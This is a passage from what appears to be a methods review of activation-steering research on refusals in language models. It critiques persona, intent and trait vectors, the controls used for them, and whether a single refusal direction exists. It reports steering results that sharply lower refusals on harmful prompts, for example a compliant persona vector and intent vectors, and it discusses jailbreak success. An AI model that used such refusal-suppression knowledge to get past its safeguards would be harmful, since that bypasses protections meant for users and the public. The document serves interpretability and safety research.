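Researchers can check for this without steering by measuring where the matched harmless prompts lie along the usual vector. In the same example, they would lie 64% of the way from the everyday prompts to the harmful ones, compared with 0% along a pure harm vector. Researchers can then steer with all three vectors at the same strength. If the topic vector raises refusals nearly as much as the usual vector does, the usual vector's effect is poor evidence that the model is responding to harm.

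The subtraction assumes that topic and harm combine additively, which may not be true inside a real model. It also depends on how well the harmful and harmless prompts are matched. If the harmful prompts still contain "secretly" more often than the harmless ones, $h$ will include that difference in wording.

Matched prompts are also useful for measuring steering effects. When Li and Kasneci added their vectors to Llama, the refusal rate on everyday Alpaca prompts didn't change for any of the three behaviors. On the innocent prompts in XSTest, it fell by 5.6, 2.4 and 4.4 points. The largest drop is about 14 of the 250 prompts. Everyday prompts couldn't have shown a drop because their refusal rate was already at or near zero before steering.

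## Steering refusals with a user persona or another concept

Some studies steer with a vector for a concept other than refusal, such as what kind of person the user is. If refusals change, they conclude that the model takes this concept into account when it decides whether to refuse.

That conclusion holds only if the vector changes the model's view of the user and the changed view in turn changes refusals. A change in refusals alone establishes neither, because the vector may act on refusal directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes the same problem for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Steering against that recognition may change safety behavior only because the vector overlaps with refusal.

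### An early study of user personas

In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 13B chat answers harmful requests more readily for some users than for others. For each persona, such as "selfish" or "altruistic", they collected about 100 first-person statements and turned each into a yes-or-no question about the user. They averaged the difference in activations between the answers "Yes" and "No", then added or subtracted the resulting vector at every token position of one layer.

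The score was the response rate, the share of 100 evaluation prompts that the model began to answer or seemed willing to answer. Without steering the rate was 39%, which left room for steering to raise or lower it. Subtracting the selfish vector raised it to 52% according to the main text, or 53% according to the results table.

The table below splits the results into the signed and unsigned parts defined in the section on dose-response curves. Positive values mean more answers and fewer refusals.

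| Persona of the user | Added | Subtracted | Signed part | Unsigned part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 23% | 53% | −15 | −1 |
| Altruistic | 38% | 38% | 0 | −1 |
| Close-minded | 31% | 48% | −8.5 | +0.5 |
| Curious | 39% | 34% | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Unlawful | 32% | 48% | −8 | +1 |
| Law-abiding | 38% | 34% | +2 | −3 |
| Power-seeking | 30% | 42% | −6 | −3 |
| Power-avoidant | 41% | 35% | +3 | −1 |
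| Prefers coffee to tea | 45% | 40% | +2.5 | +3.5 |

The selfish vector clearly affects responses. Its two rates differ by 30 points, or about 4.6 standard errors if we treat the two runs as separate samples. The 14-point rise over the unsteered model is only about two standard errors, and it is probably somewhat inflated because the group tried 18 layers and picked layer 13 for its high response rates.

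Adding the vector for a coffee drinker, the study's irrelevant trait, raised the response rate to 45%, more than adding any of the four vectors for well-meaning users did. The results therefore don't show that Llama answers more often when it represents the user as well-meaning. The evidence is stronger for the vectors for unpleasant users, where the response rate differed by 12 to 30 percentage points between adding and subtracting the vector, compared with 5 points for the coffee drinker.

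The same control gave a much less reassuring result in a preliminary test on Gemma 7B, where the response rate was 78% with the coffee vector added and 58% with it subtracted. Only two of the ten other persona vectors had a larger gap, and the gap for one of those, the vector for power-seeking users, had the opposite sign from the one expected. All the Gemma rates are inflated because they count a prompt as answered if the model answered it with steering at any tested layer.

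### Opposites that don't behave like opposites

Adding the altruistic vector gave a response rate of 38%, while subtracting the selfish one gave 53%, though the two should have similar effects if the personas are opposites. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the two personas in such a pair differently. The answer format may also contribute, since every persona vector contains the difference between "Yes" and "No". Vectors built with "Yes" as the matching answer resembled one another regardless of their meaning.

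We can cancel whatever the two vectors in a pair share by taking half the difference between their signed parts. For altruistic and selfish, this gives $(0-(-15))/2 = 7.5$ points. The other three pairs give 5.5, 5 and 4.5. All four have the expected sign, which is the study's best evidence that the trait matters. However, their average of 5.6 points is well below the 14 points in the headline result. The calculation assumes that effects add up and that the paired vectors have similar lengths.

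The shared part lowers responses in all four pairs. The coffee vector has the same format but a positive signed part, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole asymmetry.

### The remaining checks in the 2024 study

About 9% of the prompts were harmless, and the group used them to test whether the vectors act only on harmful requests. Steering affected responses to the harmful prompts far more. But if there are nine harmless prompts, no change in any of them would still be compatible with a true rate of change of up to 28%. If the model already answers most of them, steering also can't raise their response rate much.

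The scores are noisy too. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .415 among the human raters and fell to .378 when the judge model was added as a rater. If raters called half of the replies harmful, an alpha of .415 would mean that two raters disagreed on about 29% of them. The ratings also came from another experiment in the paper, and the group dropped replies that raters found uninformative, so the ratings don't show how the judge handles persona-steered text.

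Random judging errors usually make an effect look smaller, so they wouldn't explain a 30-point gap. But if the judge counts willingness to answer, a change in how replies begin could register as a change in what the model provides.

The paper reports no random directions in its main text or appendices, so the coffee vector is its only persona control for the size of the disturbance. It also doesn't state that the persona vectors had equal lengths.

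An appendix does test whether the vectors change the model's view of the user. The user says "Hi", and the model's reply begins with a statement that the user exhibits the characteristics of a persona, such as selfishness. The group compared the model's scores for "true" and "false" as the next word. Adding a vector generally favored "true", and subtracting it favored "false".

However, a vector made from "Yes" minus "No" might favor "true" after almost any statement, and the appendix describes testing each vector only on its own persona. A more convincing test would add the selfish vector and ask separately whether the user is selfish, prefers coffee or is left-handed. If the vector represents selfishness, only the first answer should change much.

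The group also copied steered activations into a new prompt and had the model describe the request. With the selfish vector subtracted, the model described a question about imitating popular brands as an attempt to avoid plagiarism. With it added, the model warned against harmful and unethical activities instead of describing the question. These replies are consistent with a change in how the model judges the user's motives, but the second is close to a refusal, and a vector containing refusal would also produce that.

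The prompt experiments give some independent support. Ghandeharioun's group also stated each persona in the prompt, which tells the model about the user without directly editing its activations. Across the eleven personas in the results table, the response rates from these prompts correlate at about .67 with the rates from adding the vectors. The two methods agree mostly on unpleasant users, whom the model helped less under both. Among the good traits, only curiosity clearly raised the response rate when stated in the prompt.

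### A newer test with better controls

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the model's own answers about its users instead of written statements. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about the users in about 58,000 conversations. The questions covered 13 attributes, from gender to whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial.

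They then trained one linear map to compress an activation into 128 numbers and another to write those numbers into a copy of the model that had not been given the conversation. They trained the maps so that the copy would give the same answers about the user as the original model. To steer toward benign intent, they averaged each of the 128 numbers across users the model classified as benign, subtracted the averages for adversarial users, and wrote the difference into the model.

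This gives direct evidence for the first link. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering changed the answer about the targeted attribute in 78% of cases, while random vectors of the same length did so in 13%. But steering also changed answers about other attributes in 37% of cases, so the change in the model's view of the user was far from selective.

For the second link, the group steered Llama on harmful prompts from StrongREJECT:

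| Vector added | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| User intent, adversarial to benign | 62% |
| User gender, female to male | 87% |
| Random directions, average of three | 87% |

The intent vector lowered refusals by 36 points, and each type of control lowered them by 11. Other vectors of the same length therefore produce nearly a third of the raw effect. The remaining 25 points are considerably better evidence than the coffee comparison, because the study matched vector lengths and used both random directions and an irrelevant trait as controls. Still, three random directions can't give a p-value below .25. The gender vector also points toward "male", which the model tends to assume by default, so a vector pointing the other way might have a different effect.

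The group concludes that the effect is specific to the user's inferred intent, but its measurements don't favor intent over several other attributes. The vectors for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a conversational manner had an average pairwise cosine similarity of .91. Any of them would probably lower refusals, and the gender control can't show which one matters.

Adversarial users are rare in ordinary chats, so Holmov and colleagues added about 31,000 adversarial prompts from a jailbreak dataset to the training data. The difference between benign and adversarial users may therefore be close to the difference between harmless and harmful requests, which is the usual refusal direction with its sign reversed. The paper doesn't report the cosine similarity between the two directions. Keeping the prompt fixed doesn't rule this out, because the vector could change how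 the model represents the request as well as the user.

The same problem affects a prediction test in the study. The positions of 390 prompts along the intent direction predicted refusals with 88% accuracy. A harmful request leads to a refusal and also makes the user look ill-intentioned, so refusals and apparent ill intent would be correlated even if the model's representation of the user had no effect on refusals.

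### Vectors for irrelevant user traits

Several user traits that shouldn't affect refusals, such as being left-handed, owning a bicycle or liking jazz, make a better control than a single trait like drinking coffee. The researcher builds each control vector with the same number of examples, wording, answer format and token position as the vector being tested, then applies it at the same strength. With 20 control traits, the p-value is .048 if the tested vector has a larger effect on refusals than all of them.

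Unlike random directions, these vectors contain many of the features common to any description of a user, including first-person wording, a personal topic and the difference between two answers. An effect larger than either produces is therefore harder to attribute to the format.

A trait that seems irrelevant to people may still affect a model's output. According to *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), changing only a user's stated risk preference can shift the phone-case color that a model chooses for that user. Steering with a gender or income vector could likewise change what the model infers about the user's intent. Researchers should choose the list of traits before looking at refusals, measure how each control vector changes the model's answers about the user, and report its cosine similarity with the refusal direction.

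Another set of controls should keep the user's wording but remove the trait, because a probe can predict a trait from activations that encode only the user's words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that Chen and colleagues trained in 2024 to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's activations. The probes used for steering were 91–96% accurate, but classifiers that used only short sequences of words and letters, rather than activations, did at least as well. The model may still represent its users, but the probes' accuracy can't show that it does.

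Suppose the statements for a selfish user contain "mine" and "my own" far more often than those for an altruistic user. A control could contrast statements that use these words without implying selfishness with statements that avoid them. If the control vector changes refusals as much as the selfish vector does, the wording is enough to explain the effect.

### The same trait in someone other than the user

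A vector meant to represent a selfish user might represent selfishness in general, and Llama might refuse more because the vector activates an unpleasant topic. To test this, the researcher builds a second vector for the same trait in another person. The pairs for the first vector could contrast "I never share my food" with "I always share my food", and the pairs for the second could contrast "My neighbor never shares his food" with "My neighbor always shares his food".

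If the user vector is $t + u$ and the neighbor vector is $t + n$, where $t$ is selfishness in general and $u$ and $n$ are specific to the person, the two vectors differ by $u - n$. If both have about the same effect on refusals at equal dose, that effect probably comes from $t$, and the study doesn't show that the model is responding to who is asking. If the user vector has a much larger effect, that claim becomes more plausible.

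The assistant's own persona is an especially important comparison. Adding a selfish vector at every token might make the model act as a selfish assistant, which could be less willing to help anyone. This would lower the response rate just as suspicion of the user would. Researchers can check for this by building a vector for a selfish assistant and by asking the steered model about itself as well as about the user.

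In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a vector built from the task preferences of a model's default Assistant character also steered the choices of other personas. Across six personas, steering from one extreme to the other raised the average probability of choosing the steered task from about .05 to .95. We therefore can't infer whose preference a vector controls from the character used to build it.

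*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) comes close to providing the comparison. Zhong and Li built vectors for a trait in the model and for the same trait in the user, but they steered only with the model vectors in their refusal experiments. Adding a "compliant" persona to Llama 3.1 8B lowered refusals on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5 7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. Of the steered Llama replies, 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, a category that mostly contains incoherent or off-topic text.

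The vector's name also overstates what it represents. To elicit the opposite of compliance, the researchers gave the model system prompts such as "Always deflect, redirect, or refuse." The resulting vector contrasts answering with refusing, so its effect on refusals is weak evidence that a separate persona controls them. The examples used to build a persona vector shouldn't mention refusing, warning or withholding information unless those behaviors are part of the claim.

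### Measuring how much refusal the vector contains

Even a carefully built persona vector may point partly along the refusal direction. Let $\hat r$ be the refusal direction at the steered layer, scaled to length one. We can split a persona vector $v$ into

$$v = (\hat r^{\top}v)\,\hat r + v_{\perp}$$

where $v_{\perp}$ is the remainder, which is perpendicular to $\hat r$. If $v$ has length 10 and a cosine of .3 with the refusal direction, its refusal component is $10 \times .3 = 3$. The remainder has length

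$$\sqrt{10^2 - 3^2} = \sqrt{91} \approx 9.54$$

Removing the refusal component shortens the persona vector from 10 to 9.54, so for a fair test the researcher should multiply the remainder by $10/9.54 \approx 1.05$ to restore the original length. The researcher should also compare the two vectors at equal off-target KL, and test the refusal component alone at its original length of 3. If that component changes refusals nearly as much as the whole vector does, the persona label adds little to the explanation.

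The refusal margin is the better score here because it has no floor or ceiling. If the whole vector shifts the margin by 2.0, the refusal component alone by 0.5 and the unscaled remainder by 1.5, most of the effect doesn't depend on the direct overlap. Even on this scale, the two smaller shifts may not add up exactly to the full one, because later layers are nonlinear.

The test is harder to interpret when the overlap is high. The selfish vector in *Who's asking?* had a cosine of .88 with the group's own refusal vector. If the selfish vector had length 10, its refusal component would have length 8.8 and the remainder 4.75. Scaling the remainder back up to length 10 would more than double it, along with any noise it contains.

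Some of that .88 probably comes from the shared format, because the group also built its refusal vector from yes-or-no questions. The average cosine between the persona vectors and the refusal vector was .59. The coffee vector's cosine with the refusal vector would be a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't report it.

The group also found that persona vectors changed responses more than its refusal vector did. Adding the refusal vector gave a response rate of 32% and subtracting it gave 42%, a signed part of −5 points, compared with −15 for the selfish vector. Two vectors with a cosine of .88 could differ this much because the part they don't share has a large effect or because one vector is longer. Without matched lengths, the comparison can't show that steering the model's view of the user controls refusals better than steering refusal directly.

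A low cosine with the refusal direction doesn't rule out direct cancellation, because the cosine doesn't measure how large the vector is compared with the activation. Zhong and Li measured cosines of −.18 in Llama and −.28 in Qwen between their compliant vector and the refusal direction, and concluded that direct cancellation can't explain the lost refusals. But if an activation has a refusal component of 3, a vector of length 15 with a cosine of −.2 cancels all of it. A study should therefore report both the refusal component the vector adds and the one already in the activation.

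Overlap also doesn't prove that a vector is contaminated. If a model becomes less helpful when it represents the user as untrustworthy, its activations will contain both that representation and the beginnings of a refusal, and a difference in means will pick up both. Building the vector from conversations with no request, or at a layer before refusal becomes detectable, helps to separate them.

### Removing the overlap in practice

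*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a March 2026 preprint, applied this kind of removal to vectors for nine behaviors, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. As mentioned in the section on random directions, overlap correlated strongly with side effects. With a jailbreak that dictates how the reply should begin, the correlation between cosine and effect on jailbreak success was between −.92 and −.95 in five of the six models. It was .15 in the smallest, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, but that model had a strong negative correlation without a jailbreak and with a second type of jailbreak.

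Removing the refusal component from the vectors weakened their effect much less than these correlations might suggest. In the preprint, the average absolute change in jailbreak success over all behaviors and strengths fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same jailbreak. Averaged over the three prompt settings, the reduction ranged from 11% to 25% across the six models.

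Even these reductions may be partly due to weaker steering. The preprint doesn't mention rescaling the vectors after the removal, and removing a direction from a vector shortens it by 13% if the cosine between them is .5. A comparison with the original vector shortened by the same amount would separate the effect of removing the direction from the effect of weaker steering.

It also reports no results for random directions. Without a jailbreak, the average change was only 1.5 to 4.2 points before the removal, and random vectors of the same length might produce part of that. Because the average uses absolute changes, increases and decreases don't cancel across vectors, so general disturbance from steering would keep the average above zero even after a perfect removal.

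The direct refusal component explains part of the side effects, but a strong correlation across nine vectors doesn't mean that it causes most of them. The preprint suggests two explanations for the remaining side effects. Vectors that overlap with one refusal direction may also contain other directions that affect refusal, and later layers may recreate the refusal component after the researcher removes it.

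### Blocking refusal in later layers

Suppose an activation has one component for distrust of the user and one for refusal. Between layers 13 and 20, the model adds half of the distrust component to the refusal component. A vector that lowers distrust by 4 and refusal by 1 at layer 13 will lower refusal at layer 20 by $1 + 4/2 = 3$. If we remove the vector's refusal component, it will still lower refusal at layer 20 by 2.

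More generally, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the layer-20 activation with respect to the layer-13 activation. Removing the overlap makes $\hat r_{13}^{\top}v_{\perp}$ zero, but adding $v_{\perp}$ at layer 13 still changes the refusal component at layer 20 by approximately $\hat r_{20}^{\top}J\,v_{\perp}$, which can be large. A vector perpendicular to the refusal direction at layer 13 can therefore still change refusals through the refusal direction at layer 20.

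To block that route, the researcher can use the test suggested for random vectors in the section on random directions. The full remainder acts, but the refusal component in each later layer stays at its unsteered value:

$$x_l' = x_l - \hat r_l\hat r_l^{\top}x_l + \hat r_l\hat r_l^{\top}x_l^{0}$$

Here $x_l$ is the steered activation at layer $l$ and $x_l^0$ is the activation at the same token without steering. Setting the component to zero instead would be ordinary ablation, which can remove refusals by itself. The steered and unsteered runs have the same tokens only until their replies diverge, so the test works best with the refusal margin measured at the first token of the reply.

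| Remainder alone, at equal dose | Remainder with later refusal components held fixed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect | Little effect | The original vector mostly added or removed refusal directly |
| Strong effect | Little effect | The vector changes something that later layers convert into refusal |
| Strong effect | Strong effect | The effect takes another route, such as a different refusal direction or a general disturbance |

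A vector that really represents the user's intent could give the middle result, since the model's representation of the user would have to influence refusal somewhere. That result therefore shouldn't be treated as a failed control. But random directions might produce it too, so they and the irrelevant traits should also go through both tests.

Zhong and Li's layer experiments show how quickly an added vector can affect later computation. They added the compliant vector to Llama at layer 20 and then removed everything along its direction at a single layer. Removal at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, as expected, because it takes out the vector they had just added. Removal at layer 22 brought them back to 85.9%, and removal at layer 24 to only 49.8%, probably because other parts of the activation had already changed by then.

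Because these removals target the persona direction, they can't show whether the change passes through the refusal direction. In a separate run, adding the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 raised refusals from 1.6% to 65.5%. We would expect this increase if the persona vector had lowered the refusal component, but a strong enough refusal vector could also produce refusals in a model whose refusal component had not changed.

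## From a specific effect to a specific representation

If a refusal vector passes every control described so far, the researcher can claim that it steers refusals better than the control directions do.

A direction that nobody tried might still work just as well. The model might have several refusal directions, and the vector might be a mixture of them. The vector might affect only the opening words of a refusal. Without steering, the model might refuse through a mechanism that doesn't involve this direction.

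### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behavior alone can't single out one steering vector. Their argument concerns the logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. For a small intervention of strength $\alpha$, the logits on prompt $x$ change roughly in proportion to the vector:

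$$o(x, v) \approx o_0(x) + \alpha\,J(x)\,v$$

Here $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The argument then has five steps:

1. The network is smooth enough for this approximation to hold.
2. The prompts are varied enough that different levels of the concept produce different activations.
3. Steering at this layer can affect the output at all, so $J$ has a rank of at least 1.
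4. Some nonzero vector $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so $Jv_0 = 0$.
5. Therefore $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, and $v + v_0$ produces the same logits as $v$. Since $v_0$ can have any length, infinitely many vectors do.

The first three steps are mild assumptions. The conclusion depends on the fourth, which doesn't follow from them. The paper's support for the fourth step is that the effective rank of $J$ is often smaller than the number of dimensions.

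Suppose that, on a given prompt, an activation has three coordinates $(a, b, c)$ and later layers turn it into a refusal margin of $2a + b$. Adding $(1,0,0)$, $(0,2,0)$ or $(1,0,5)$ raises the margin by 2, so measuring the margin on that prompt can't distinguish these vectors, even though the first two are perpendicular.

A second prompt can distinguish the three vectors. If later layers compute $2a + c$ on that prompt, the vectors raise the margin by 2, 0 and 7. Only multiples of $(1,-2,-2)$ have no effect on either prompt, and a third prompt could rule those out too. So the fourth step needs a $v_0$ that has no effect on any prompt, a much stronger condition than having no effect on one. Measuring more outputs also narrows the set of vectors that have no effect. Models have far more tokens than residual-stream dimensions, so $J$ could have full rank, in which case every nonzero vector would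 have some effect.

In practice, many directions probably have almost no effect, which is enough for an approximate version of the argument. The *FishBack* estimates in the section on dose also suggest that a few directions account for most of a model's sensitivity on a given prompt.

A researcher who can steer a layer can also read its activations, which contain information that the outputs don't. If harmful prompts change only $a$ in the example, $(1,0,0)$ matches what the model does without steering and $(0,2,0)$ does not. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that claims about representations need constraints beyond behavioral tests, such as sparsity or stability across environments, though they didn't test whether these would identify a unique vector. They stress that steering still works and that their result limits only what people can infer from steering.

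### The experiments on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B at the middle layer with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, but not refusal. They added to each vector $v$ a random vector perpendicular to it. They then steered the models on 100 new prompts with and without this addition, and used classifiers to score the trait in the replies.

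They measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as equivalence. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Chance alone would give about 0.11 if the two sets of 100 scores were independent, so there is little sign that the added vectors changed the traits.

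This agrees with the argument but tests only a weak form of it, because every vector in the comparison contains all of $v$. In a separate test with added vectors as long as $v$, the addition moved the next-token logits 54% to 105% as far as $v$ had, so the outputs differed. The paper defines equivalent vectors as those that produce identical outputs. These vectors therefore aren't equivalent, although a formality classifier doesn't detect the differences.

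The paper instead emphasizes that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing $v$ with a random vector did, with a ratio between 0.47 and 0.73. But the replacement both removes the effect of $v$ and adds that of the random vector. If these two effects were unrelated and equally large, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ even without any special equivalence. Qwen's ratios all lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

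Another test compared each vector with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet $d$ never exceeded 0.26. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where $d$ was 0.19. Two vectors that point in partly opposite directions could score alike because they produce the same effect through different mechanisms, because neither changed sentiment much, or because both disrupted the model in a general way. Subtracting each vector as well as adding it would help distinguish these explanations.

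One result goes against equivalence, with $d$ reaching about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to build the vectors. The paper attributes this to greater variance in the classifier's scores, but greater variance would by itself make $d$ smaller.

The evidence for a large set of ineffective directions is also indirect, because it comes from how activations vary over 200 prompts rather than from $J$. With one activation per prompt, the data can vary along at most 199 directions, regardless of what the model's outputs depend on. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't shown that the space in which activations vary is the same as the space that affects the outputs.

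The algebra is therefore more convincing than the experiments. It means that a refusal rate is a weak basis for choosing between vectors, because it reduces each reply to one yes-or-no label. The content of the replies can show differences between vectors that don't appear in the rate.

### One refusal direction or many

Joad and colleagues built separate vectors for eleven kinds of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the vectors had much the same effect, raising refusals from 50% to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless prompts.

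That agreement is partly a ceiling effect, since the vectors differed more at moderate strengths (see the section on dose-response curves). The vector for incomplete requests in Qwen was an exception, leaving the two rates nearly unchanged at 50% and 47%.

The cosines need a baseline too. For ten of the eleven vectors, the group subtracted the average activation on the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the averages for two refusal categories and the harmless pool lie in three perpendicular directions from a common center, all at the same distance. The two difference vectors would then have a cosine of exactly 0.5, although they share only the subtracted average. A cosine near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence for a shared refusal component, and it doesn't show separate mechanisms either.

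Ablation separated the vectors more clearly. The table shows the share of harmful prompts, drawn from all the categories, that the model normally refused but no longer refused after ablation.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from one category (range over eleven) | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| Built from a mixture of all eleven | 87% | 70% | 81% |

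A simple geometric model can account for both the addition and the ablation results. Let each category's direction be

$$r_i = \frac{s + p_i}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $s$ is a component shared by all the categories, $p_i$ is specific to category $i$, and all of these have length one and are perpendicular. Any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Adding any of them adds some of $s$, so a large enough dose of any one can cause refusals.

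For an activation $s + p_j$ from category $j$, ablating that category's own direction removes the whole activation, ablating another category's direction leaves half of $s$, and ablating the average of all eleven directions removes $s$ completely. One shared direction could therefore explain why the vectors seem interchangeable when added but transfer poorly when ablated. This doesn't establish whether $s$ represents refusal or just whatever separates the refused prompts from the harmless pool.

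As Joad and colleagues summarize it, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that several independent directions can mediate refusal and form "concept cones". In geometry, a cone contains every mixture of its members with positive weights. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a distinction in its title that matters when naming a vector. Joad and colleagues cite it as evidence that safety-related directions may already be present in earlier layers and at the last token of the user's message. A vector taken at that token might therefore represent harm, while one taken just before the reply might represent the decision to refuse.

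### What defenders of a single direction can reply

The title of the 2024 paper says that a single direction mediates refusal. This can be true even if other directions also mediate it, just as one switch can control a light that has two switches. Finding more directions would show that the first isn't unique, but the experiment doesn't depend on its being unique.

The best support for this reply comes from Wang and colleagues, who asked how many directions are needed for reliable control. They call a behavior $t$-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the number of directions rises to $t$ and then levels off. They used three methods to extract one, two, three or five directions, and tested addition and ablation. For safety refusals, one direction did nearly as well as several in both models.

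The study also found that one direction was enough in Qwen whether it came from the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, a singular value decomposition of the differences, or a principal component analysis. In Llama, only the first two worked. Principal component analysis subtracts the average difference before looking for variation, so its first direction may miss what the harmful prompts have in common. The other two methods keep the average and may produce nearly the same vector when the differences point in similar directions. The paper doesn't report cosines between the directions, so it's unclear how distinct they are.

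Defenders can also point out that better-matched prompts give closer directions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to safety. It used 213 sets of four prompts, each with one prompt for each kind of refusal and a similar prompt for each that the model answers. The two refusal directions had separate controls, so they didn't share a harmless average. At the layer where the directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models.

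Part of this agreement may come from matching the prompts by topic. The knowledge prompts ask about fictional things but keep the topics of the safety prompts, such as private phone numbers or forged documents, so a model might decline some of them for safety reasons as well.

The single-direction claim is therefore strongest for safety refusals in the models tested, and it doesn't extend to every kind of refusal. Wang and colleagues found that ablating the safety directions had little effect on refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything, so "the refusal direction" is too broad a name even for a vector that controls safety refusals very well.

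### Vectors that favor certain words

A vector could raise refusals just by making words like "sorry" more likely. Once a reply opens that way, ordinary text generation tends to complete it as a refusal. Kazei's optimized direction, described in the section on dose-response curves, did something close to this. Random and shuffled-label controls don't rule out this possibility, because such a vector would outperform them.

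Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested a similar possibility by changing how answers are written while keeping the vector fixed. They used NormBank, a dataset about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built vectors from questions where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector meant to favor "expected" should make the model more likely to answer C, but that result alone doesn't show whether the vector promotes the meaning or the letter.

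The group therefore reassigned the letters. If A now means "expected", a vector that represents the meaning should make A more likely, while one that represents the letter should still make C more likely. The table shows the average effects in four models, minus the effects of random vectors of the same length. Each effect is measured as the difference in log-likelihood between the target answer and the contrasting answer.

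| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect following the original letters | Effect following the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under every new assignment, the letters explain the effect better than the meanings do. A larger test that also varied the order of the options and the symbols ruled out row position as the cause. The pattern also held on questions that the unsteered models answered correctly under all six assignments, so confusion about the new labels can't explain it.

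Most of the effect came from a small part of each vector. The group found the directions to which the choice between letters was most sensitive and split each vector into the part within those directions and the remainder. The part within them had only 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%. Taking the vectors from the end of the scenario, before the model had processed the answer options, cut the effect from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale.

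The result varies by model and task, so the test has to be run for each. In the larger test, Qwen's vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, vectors followed the letter more on average. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, OK or good, they followed the meaning more under all five new assignments.

Gao and colleagues also tested a published refusal vector on two Llama-2 models. It produced a large gain when the models chose between answers A and B, but not when they wrote their own replies, where the judges' scores changed by −0.13 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector showed the reverse pattern, lowering the two-choice score by 0.48 while raising sycophancy in written replies by 1.11.

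The usual refusal direction comes from prompts without answer letters, but it could similarly reflect the opening word of the response. Arditi and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding vectors from the last fifth of the layers. The depth results on NormBank support that precaution, since the letter effect exceeded the meaning effect three-quarters of the way through the models but not halfway.

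A test for refusals could likewise change the words the model uses to decline. A system prompt could tell the model to begin with "BLUE" if it will decline and "GREEN" if it will help, and a second prompt could swap the two words. A vector that promotes the decision to refuse should make "BLUE" more likely under the first rule and "GREEN" more likely under the second, while a vector that only favors "sorry" should make neither more likely. The researcher would first have to check that the unsteered model follows both rules and that the added instruction doesn't change how often it refuses.

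### Evidence from the model's own activations

To show that the model uses the direction itself, a study needs evidence that some components write it and that later ones read it.

If refusals fail when the direction is ablated, at a dose matched as described earlier, something the model wrote there probably mattered. But ablation can overstate the direction's role by removing other information that lies along it, or understate it if the model has a backup. Joad and colleagues describe work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features, which stay inactive until earlier refusal features are suppressed. A model with such features could keep refusing after a direction it normally uses is ablated.

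Researchers can gather evidence without steering by measuring where each prompt's activations lie along the direction and checking whether that position predicts refusal. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts is not enough, because harmfulness changes both the position and the refusal rate. It is more informative to compare prompts of about equal harmfulness that the model sometimes refuses, or several wordings of one request.

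Even then, a direction can predict one kind of refusal well and another poorly. In the study of knowledge and safety refusals, classifiers trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from answered prompts with 80–86% accuracy. Classifiers trained on knowledge refusals reached 58–63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

Researchers can also use natural variation to judge how large a steering effect should be. Suppose harmful prompts lie 3 units further along the direction than matched harmless ones, and adding one unit raises the refusal margin by 0.5. If both relationships are linear, the direction accounts for about $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ points of the natural difference in margin. If that difference is 8 points, most of it must have other causes, even though steering with a large enough coefficient could produce all 8.

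Researchers can find which components write a direction by measuring how much each one adds along it. The study of two refusal types scored each attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention step, by its contribution to the direction specific to knowledge refusals. Ablating the ten highest-scoring heads reduced the activation along that direction much more than ablating random heads did. This identifies components that write the direction but not those that read it, because the study measured the activation and not the model's replies.

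### Activation patching and mediation

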